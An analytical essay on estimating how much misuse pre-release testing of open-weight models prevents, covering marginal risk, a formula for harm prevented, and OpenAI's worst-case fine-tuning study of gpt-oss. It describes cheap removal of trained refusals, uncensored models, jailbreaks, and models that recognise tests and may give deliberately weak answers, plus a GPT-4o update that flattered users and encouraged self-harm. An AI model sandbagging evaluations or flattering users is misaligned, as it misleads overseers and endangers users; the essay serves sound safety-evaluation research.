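# How much misuse does pre-release testing of open-weight AI models prevent?

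## Open models, pre-release tests and the quantity to be measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, modify and, with enough computing power, run. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights too, and users can reach the model only through a chatbot or a programming interface.

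Pre-release testing evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its developer publishes the weights. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filtered training data or monitoring of a hosted service. Most of this testing is voluntary, although the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some risk-management practices by law. It is also patchy. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper recommends, and most met none.

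Those figures describe how much testing takes place. Estimating how much misuse it prevents is harder, and first requires explaining what a developer loses by publishing weights and what a test could change.

### What a developer gives up on release

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Microsoft could delete only its own copy, and by then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the weights and put them back online at GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

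A fault in a closed model is easier to fix than one in an open-weight model, because the developer can correct it for every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it, and an attacker who prefers the old version can keep using it.

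The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. None of this works when people run the weights on their own machines. The developer also cannot trace a particular case of misuse back to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

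Further training can also remove a model's trained refusals, because they are tendencies in its weights. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them off. An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Most attackers need no skill to obtain one, because a capable group can do the work once and publish the result. Tse and colleagues point out that removing refusals from the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This limits who can do the work, but not who can download the result.

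Some control remains after release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists another option, which is for the developer to publish a safer replacement so that people stop using a flawed model sooner. Neither measure stops a determined attacker who has already saved the file, so the developer's last chance to make a single decision that covers every copy is before release.

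The developer's loss of control also makes open weights useful. Researchers can study the model's internals, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and people can adapt the model to languages that large developers neglect. When a developer withholds weights because of a test result, others lose these benefits whether or not the result was right.

### Four kinds of test

Refusal tests are the simplest. The tester sends the model a set of harmful requests and counts how often it declines, usually adding similar-looking harmless requests to check whether it refuses too much. When the American company Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling in 2026, one such set covered 17 languages and requests in text, images and sound. A refusal test shows how the model behaves when users have not modified it, and the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that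 refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. For dangerous capabilities, the tasks might be questions about pathogens or exercises in breaking into a computer system. Benchmarks are repeatable and make models easy to compare. But the score depends heavily on whether safeguards are in place, because a model that refuses half the questions will look half as able. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and they argue that either result alone can mislead. For open-weight models, the result without safeguards matters more because an attacker can remove them.

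In red-teaming, people search a model for weaknesses and dangerous uses without a fixed list of questions. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling to red-team it. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for attempts by the model to escape control, while FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The value of a red team's findings depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. Testers who have the weights can go further than any outside user of a hosted model by training the model to comply with harmful requests, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling and OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

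A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task over a stated baseline. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the baseline, such as an internet connection, then set them all the same task and compare the results. The improvement is called uplift. Of the four designs, this one comes closest to measuring whether a release would help an attacker. It needs recruits, weeks of work and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The tests that Thinking Machines described for Inkling don't include such a trial.

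Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes all four less dependable, because a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

### From a test result to prevented harm

A test prevents nothing by itself, a problem medicine has dealt with for decades. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of guidance for judging medical tests, notes that testing rarely improves health directly. Accuracy has to lead to better diagnoses, better diagnoses have to lead to better treatment, and the treatment has to work. A test can fail to improve health at any of these steps. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99 per cent accurate for a condition with no effective treatment. *DECIDE-Lab* describes a patient who is already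 so unlikely to need treatment that no test result would change the doctor's decision.

Both cases have close counterparts in AI. A developer may intend to publish the model's weights regardless of the test result, or it may respond to a bad result by retraining the model to refuse harmful requests, which an attacker can undo.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove the general version in a small mathematical model of a company that evaluates an AI system and repairs it. If the company cannot adjust its repairs to what the evaluation reveals, because it has no capacity for repair or fixed its repair schedule in advance, expected losses are the same with and without evaluation. The company then loses whatever it spent on the evaluation, however large the sample and however accurate the scores. Their example is a customer-facing system that conducts job interviews,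 but the proof does not depend on that, and for open weights "repair" can be replaced with "release decision".

Writers on AI safety have accepted the premise for some time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) presented evaluation as a source of evidence for decisions about training, deployment and security. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) turns this into a method for designing tests, in which the designer first identifies the decision the test will inform, then the threat, then the capabilities that the threat requires, and finally the score at which such a capability counts as dangerous.

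The developer of an open-weight model can withhold the weights altogether, delay them, or release the model in stages. Thinking Machines delayed the weights of Inkling-Small, a smaller version of the Inkling model it launched in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that these weights would follow after testing, and the company had published them by the end of the month. In a staged release, the developer first gives a few users access through a hosted service, then opens it to the public under monitoring, and only then offers the weights for download. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the company published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. These cases show that developers can schedule testing before publication,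 but not whether a bad result would have stopped them from publishing.

The developer can also alter the model, though how much this achieves depends on the change. Refusals are easy to remove, but it is much harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired. The UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering harmful material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. But a developer that discovers the problem by testing the finished model may have to train it again from scratch to filter the data.

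This expense is one reason a test can have an effect before anyone runs it. A developer that expects a demanding evaluation may filter its training data or leave a dangerous subject out of training. The model then passes and no release decision changes, so anyone counting changed decisions would conclude that the test had no effect. This kind of preparation is probably the hardest of the routes to measure.

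Finally, developers can use test results to warn defenders. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare before the public release. The developer of an open-weight model could do the same. Unlike the other routes, a warning needs no change to the release, and repairing a vulnerability also protects against attacks that use other models.

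### Absolute risk, marginal risk and harm prevented

People arguing about open weights often confuse three quantities. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from misuse of a model. Marginal risk is the harm that releasing the model adds to the harm that would have happened with existing tools. The harm prevented by testing is the expected harm if the developer releases the model untested, minus the expected harm if the developer tests it first.

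Absolute risk, marginal risk and the harm prevented by testing can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to publish a model that is about as good at writing fraudulent messages as several that criminals can already download. Many criminals would switch to it and use it to steal 40 million dollars over a year. With the older models, they would have stolen 38 million. The absolute risk is therefore 40 million dollars a year, and the marginal risk is 2 million. The developer tests the model, finds that it resembles the existing ones and publishes it, so testing prevents no harm. If the model had been far better than the existing ones, the marginal risk would have been large, but testing would still have prevented no harm if it had missed the difference.

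Release decisions are usually based on marginal risk, which has the known weakness that the result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. With the later baseline, each new model can look acceptable while total risk keeps rising. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a more serious form of the problem in safety policies that allow a company to relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company can easily misjudge the competitor's model, and if several companies reason this way, they can lower the standard for all of them.

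Counting absolute risk alone would attribute to a new model crimes that would have happened anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is stated as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An estimate of harm prevented must also be marginal, because a test can prevent only harm that would not have happened without the release. The total increase in risk still needs separate attention, because many small increases can add up to a large one even if no single test shows cause for concern.

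### The marginal-risk framework

The standard method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps, to be taken separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: name the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and the way they would go about it.
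2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

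The second and third steps are especially important. An open model may be able to describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but its release adds little risk if the same description is in an encyclopaedia. In a summary for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers who developed the framework call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it lacked a comparison with closed models or existing technology such as web search. When they applied the framework to seven published analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but taken alone they could not show that open models had increased the risk.

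Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without skill produce them on ordinary devices, and there were documented victims. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders had good tools. Models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities, as the results with Mythos Preview show, so the 2024 assessment of cybersecurity needs to be repeated for each new generation of open models. The method allows for this, because in its last step the assessor states assumptions about how capabilities will develop.

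The framework compares a world in which a model's weights are public with one in which they are not, whereas the value of testing is the difference between releasing a model untested and testing it first. No change to a release can prevent more harm than the release would have added. Testing can therefore prevent little harm by changing the release when marginal risk is low, and when marginal risk is high, the amount it prevents depends on what the test finds and what the developer does next. The framework was also not offered as a complete basis for release decisions. It has no way of weighing benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

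### The formula

The missing links can be written as a product. Suppose that with probability p a new model gives attackers something they lack, and that in this case its release adds harm at a rate h per year for t years, until a substitute appears. A substitute is another model or tool that would give an attacker about the same help. The expected added harm of releasing the model untested is p × h × t. Testing alters this only if the test detects the problem, with probability s, and the finding then changes the release, with probability c. The change removes a share m of the added harm. Expected harm after testing is therefore p × h × t × (1 − s × c × m), and subtracting it from the first figure gives the harm prevented:

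V = p × s × c × m × h × t

V comes out in whatever unit h uses, such as deaths, victims or dollars.

| Term | Meaning | Step that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model gives attackers something they lack | Comparing the model with what attackers can already use |
| s | Chance that the test detects this, if it is so | Testing the model with its safeguards removed |
| c | Chance that the finding changes the release | Finding out what test results change |
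| m | Share of the added harm that the change removes | Finding out what test results change |
| h | Added harm per year | Measuring how much a model helps people do harm; counting documented misuse |
| t | Years until a substitute appears | Comparing the model with what attackers can already use |

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The value of s should be the share of dangerous models that the test would catch, not the share of all models that it flags. The value of c should be the chance that, when the test has found a real problem, the developer makes a change it would not have made without the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three ways for evaluation to fail: a capability stays undetected, people misunderstand its significance, or other priorities override an accurate result. The first lowers s and the other two lower c.

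The value of m depends on the kind of change. Permanently withholding the weights gives m = 1, because the formula counts harm only until a substitute arrives. A delay of d years gives an m of roughly d/t, if harm accrues evenly and the delay is shorter than t, the wait for a substitute. For example, if a model would have had no substitute for a year, a three-month delay removes about a quarter of the added harm. Extra refusal training may give an m close to zero against capable attackers, and filtering the training data may give an intermediate value that depends on the subject.

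The term h covers only what a model adds to a type of crime, not all of that crime. Estimating it therefore requires evidence of how much the model improves what an attacker can do, and of the base rate, which is how often such attacks occur in a stated population and period.

The developer has no control over t, which depends on what other developers do. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how one developer judged its open-weight release safe under its own internal framework, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Where that is the pattern, even a flawless test followed by a firm refusal to publish delays the availability of similar capabilities by only weeks. If the other developers were also testing and holding back their models, t would be longer.

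Because the terms are multiplied, when one is near zero, improving the others does little to raise the product. Doubling a test's sensitivity prevents no misuse if the company never acts on the result. Zhang and Esposito similarly conclude, for their own case, that the budget for evaluation cannot be judged separately from the budget for repair. The terms h and t may also rise together, since a model well ahead of its rivals could do more harm each year and keep its lead for longer. Multiplying their averages would then understate the result. It is safer to calculate the product separately for each kind of misuse and each class of model, then add up the results.

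The product omits two effects that would lower the net value of testing and two that would raise it. The first is false alarms, which find danger in a model that adds none and can hold back a harmless release. The second is lost benefits, meaning the research, competition and private use that people forgo whenever a developer withholds or delays weights, even when the alarm was justified. Testing would be worth more if developers build less dangerous models because they expect the test, and if warnings let defenders prepare. V can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what testing is worth. False alarms and lost benefits matter most when a law makes testing compulsory, because the law then imposes them on developers of harmless models too.

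## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A test shows only what the tested version of a model will do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training removed the refusals and gave it practice in biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Both scores are correct, but an attacker who has the weights can use the second version.

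A refusal score for the released version of a model doesn't show the most help an attacker could get by removing its safeguards, and it can be misleading even about the unmodified model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this open-weight model refused almost every direct request for harmful help but complied with nearly all of them under attack.

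Like Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. The difference between the two results shows how much of a model's apparent safety an attacker can remove. Few developers had published results from tests without safeguards by then. Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that only the gpt-oss documentation covered tests after tampering. Thinking Machines' 2026 study of Inkling added a second example.

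Testers usually use worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train the model further to remove its refusals and raise its dangerous capability, then measure what it can do. Attackers can also merge two models or cut out part of one, and Casper and colleagues warn that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. The right test also depends on the type of model, since some biological models work with genetic or protein sequences instead of conversation, and a refusal rate has little meaning for them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for these models that checks whether fine-tuning or probing the model's internal states recovers knowledge the developer tried to leave out.

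### What it costs to remove refusals

The first measurements date from 2023, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises them. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples to remove safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large chat model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken refusals, so a business that adapts a model for ordinary work may damage its safeguards by accident. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, so closed models are vulnerable too, although a developer can shut down such a service.

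Researchers responded with training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove. Papers proposing these defences often report that they survive hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps (updates of the model's weights). Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. It's unclear whether collecting the training data would be a more serious obstacle.

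In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), a study of a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one red-teamer reduced the model's refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent while keeping its core capabilities. This took about ten hours and less than 500 dollars of computing. The researchers rated Kimi K2.5 close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were far more capable than anything available in 2023, yet removing refusals still cost only hundreds of dollars. The small computing bill also qualifies the warning from Tse and colleagues about the largest models, although the work probably did take expertise.

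People without that expertise can download an uncensored model. In a pilot study of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse, published in July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported almost no guardrails in the uncensored open-weight models it tested.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which studies why defences wear away as training continues, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Careless training can produce a model that agrees to everything but answers badly, so a tester should publish the refusal rate together with scores on ordinary benchmarks, before and after removing the safeguards. If general ability has dropped sharply, the tester has damaged the model, and its dangerous-capability score will be too low.

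### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues, all at the company, carried out the most detailed published study of this kind. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much better equipped than the red-teamer who modified Kimi K2.5.

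The researchers fine-tuned the model to remove refusals by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0 per cent, and with mild adjustments the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also fine-tuned it to raise its capability in a dangerous field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in a computer terminal. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous there and didn't expect extra training to change that.

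OpenAI's internal standard for serious danger is a level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
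|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
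| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |

The expert baselines are of different kinds. The 80 per cent for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answer to each question, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat 63 per cent, the 80th percentile of individual experts. The card also puts o3 first on this test, whereas the paper puts fine-tuned gpt-oss a point ahead. The paper's figures come from a near-final version of the model and the card's from the release version, so a one-point gap either way means little.

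SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, but both were competitive with the fine-tuned model in OpenAI's follow-up comparisons. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

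OpenAI ran two kinds of cybersecurity test. In the first, capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, fine-tuning appeared to raise the score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and according to the model card the result was 3 percentage points below o3's. The second kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. OpenAI used five, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and every model scored 0 per cent on all of them unaided. The paper implies that there were some successes when the researchers supplied hints, but the model card reports none.

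Fine-tuning helped in biology mainly because it removed refusals and improved the model's use of the browser. Neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, and extra practice at hacking exercises added little.

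These reasons suggest that the cyber result may not hold for later models. If the obstacle is a lack of general competence at long tasks, each new generation could overcome it without any special training. The American and British government AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, on a simulated corporate network, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in 2026. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack. Its safeguards also allowed it to help develop software exploits, so an attacker might not need to remove them for this kind of work.

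### Outside review and the limits of the comparison

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Some of these changes improved the test, such as adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and building a new benchmark from unpublished procedures.

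METR (2025) reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement and didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, with data it could obtain. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly carried out the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores but can't tell how far they are from the thresholds.

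Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the competing open models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. Whichever models a tester compares, small differences between them don't mean much unless all of them get the same treatment. Some of the cyber scores also have margins of error several points wide, and most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps that would hold an attacker back.

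Benchmark scores also leave out how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, and how often it invents facts. Thinking Machines addressed part of this problem when it tested Inkling. It asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, its adaptability or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

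### How a test can miss a capability

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model to show its full ability. Under-elicitation means the tester stops short of what an attacker could achieve, which lowers s because a dangerous model then looks safe. It can result from any of the tester's choices about the attacker's budget, the tools, the training data, the number of attempts and when to stop. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility for the cyber scores in its model card, calling them likely lower bounds.

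#### The attacker's budget

A test's budget is too small if real attackers could spend more than the tester assumed. Zhang (2026) finds in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that testers often leave such assumptions unstated. Zhang proposes that, before the test begins, they describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, testers in two studies could use "a skilled attacker" to mean very different people.

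Wallace and colleagues did state their assumptions, after METR asked for more detail. They assumed a generous budget for the attacker, perhaps more generous than it first appears. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to the model card. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour, that is about 4 million dollars, itself a seven-figure sum. If an attacker at the upper end of the assumed range could not train such a model from scratch, it would mostly be for lack of expertise and data.

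OpenAI's study doesn't cover every attacker or accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI counted that as out of scope, although anyone could use those weights. A tester can check whether a budget is large enough by repeating the fine-tuning at several levels of spending and plotting the scores. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the tester has found only a minimum for what the model can do. OpenAI left cost estimates for follow-up, so readers can't tell how much an attacker would need to spend to match its results.

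#### The tools

A model that answers from memory may look much weaker than the same model with a browser, specialised software or a program that keeps track of a long task. Wallace and colleagues used basic tools. They note that earlier research got better results with more elaborate setups, in which one copy of a model delegates work to others.

Testers can look for this problem in the records of failed attempts. Better tools might help a model that failed because a command timed out or because it misread a tool's output, but they may not help much if the model lacked knowledge. Several of the failures in OpenAI's cyber tests were of the first kind. The researchers reasonably treat them as evidence of weak general ability, but a patient attacker with a better set-up might be able to fix them. OpenAI tried having the model propose several next actions and choose among them, which brought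 only minor gains.

#### The training data

Fine-tuning can bring out only abilities that its examples exercise. OpenAI's cyber training set had 264 challenges, with good coverage of cryptography but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. A model trained on it may get better at puzzles without improving at the work a criminal would want done. In biology, METR found that the training data didn't resemble ProtocolQA closely enough. This mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not outscored the experts. OpenAI added suitable data, and the fine-tuned model still fell short.

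Casper and colleagues report that the choice of data strongly affects how well hostile fine-tuning works. A tester can check whether data is limiting the score by training on two or more datasets and comparing the results on tasks found in none of them. A large difference shows that it is. This check cannot make up for knowledge the model never had, and Wallace and colleagues accept that further training on documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the biology scores.

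#### The number of attempts

Many tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set number of tries. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and used the results to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12, a measure called pass@12. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

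If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of them would pass 46 per cent of the time with 12 attempts and more than 99 per cent with 100. In practice, a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues replaced the exponent k with k^α, where α allows for the similarity between attempts. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 per cent on the professional set.

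Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the crime. Someone searching published code for flaws can make that many because nobody is watching, but someone trying to enter a live network would probably be noticed first. The tester should set k to suit the attacker, and publish the curve so that others can read off the result for a different k.

A model that scores zero may still succeed occasionally. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each cyber range evaluation. If the trials are independent, 30 failures are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The recorded failures make such a high rate unlikely for gpt-oss, but the zero score alone does not rule it out.

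Averages can also hide what a model is capable of. Kimi K3 got about halfway through its simulated attack on average, but TechInformed reported that it completed the whole attack once. The best closed models had done so in six or seven of ten attempts. The test could also exaggerate the danger, because the network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

#### The stopping rule

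A tester has to decide when to stop fine-tuning and when to end each attempt at a task. OpenAI used scores on Cybench, a separate set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop its cyber training. This is sound practice because too much training on a small dataset can make a model worse at everything else. But the result then depends on Cybench, and those scores might stop improving while training was still improving some other skill.

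Limits on individual attempts can be just as important. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg and Gottumukkala, 2026) tested models on the defensive task of turning reports about hackers into rules that detect them. At the benchmark's standard limit of 70 messages, the leading open-weight and closed models were indistinguishable. With more turns, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74, against 0.71 for Grok-4.6 and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5. It cost $2 a run, compared with $28 for Grok and $50 for Claude. A tester who kept the limit would have missed how well the cheaper model could do with more turns, and an attacker has no reason to keep to a limit.

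This kind of under-elicitation is fairly easy to spot. Many attempts will hit the limit before the model finishes or stops on its own, and the scores will still be rising when training ends. Testers can usually detect this from a report of how each run ended, without a new experiment.

### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so might refuse more often or give deliberately weak answers. Extra refusals distort a test of the released version, but they matter little after training has brought refusals close to zero. Deliberately weak answers could survive that training and would lower the capability score.

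Worst-case fine-tuning offers some protection against a model underperforming on purpose, because it rewards correct answers. The protection is strongest on the tasks used in training. A comparison by OpenAI also provides some evidence, although its purpose was to study the effect of using less biology data. It found that gpt-oss and the closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability, also had similar biology scores. If only one of them had been underperforming on purpose in biology, its score should have been lower. Wallace and colleagues do not include test recognition in their list of limits.

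There is still little evidence from 2026 that an open model has scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities because it recognised that it was being tested. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covered both the model's awareness of testing and its sensitivity to how it was run. One set-up used Moonshot's own service, with extended reasoning and a filter on requests, and the other used the published weights on another company's computers, with reasoning switched off and no filter. Because the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed together, a difference in behaviour between the two set-ups can't by itself show that the model had recognised a test. A cleaner design would keep the set-up fixed and vary only the signs that a test is under way.

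Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model with a browser may find the answers online, and if this goes unnoticed, it inflates the score and can cause a false alarm. OpenAI therefore blocked sites that held solutions to its hacking challenges, and the researchers saw no cheating with the browser in those tests.

### What the studies reveal about sensitivity

Measuring s, the share of dangerous models that a test would catch, requires a group of models already shown to be dangerous by other evidence, just as measuring the sensitivity of a medical test requires patients known to have the disease. The gpt-oss study covers one model and found that it was below the threshold. The study cannot establish whether this finding was correct or the test missed a dangerous model. Even if the finding was correct, it does not help estimate s, because there was no danger to detect.

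More studies of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Even if a method correctly flagged ten out of ten models known to be dangerous, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. No such group of ten exists for biological weapons, and creating one would mean waiting for attacks.

It helps to split s into two parts:

s = e × r

Here e is the chance that the tester brings out the dangerous capability, and r is the chance that the benchmarks and threshold then register it as dangerous. If e were 0.8 and r were 0.7, for example, s would be 0.56. Better fine-tuning raises e but doesn't change r, which depends on whether the benchmark resembles the real task and whether the threshold is set at the right level. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds make r especially hard for outsiders to judge.

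In biology, testing only the released version can miss a capability that fine-tuning reveals, as the score of zero on Gryphon Free Response shows. Replacing that test with worst-case fine-tuning must raise e for any danger that refusals hide. The gain is smaller in cybersecurity, because refusals rarely hid what gpt-oss could do. OpenAI also tried several other ways of raising the cyber scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Similar results from different methods make a large undetected capability less likely, although all of OpenAI's attempts used similar tools and data.

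Researchers could measure e more directly by giving a model harmless but unusual skills, hiding those skills behind trained refusals or deliberately poor answers, and asking a separate team to find them. The share of skills the team found would be an estimate of e for that kind of concealment. The estimate might not hold for skills a model had acquired by itself.

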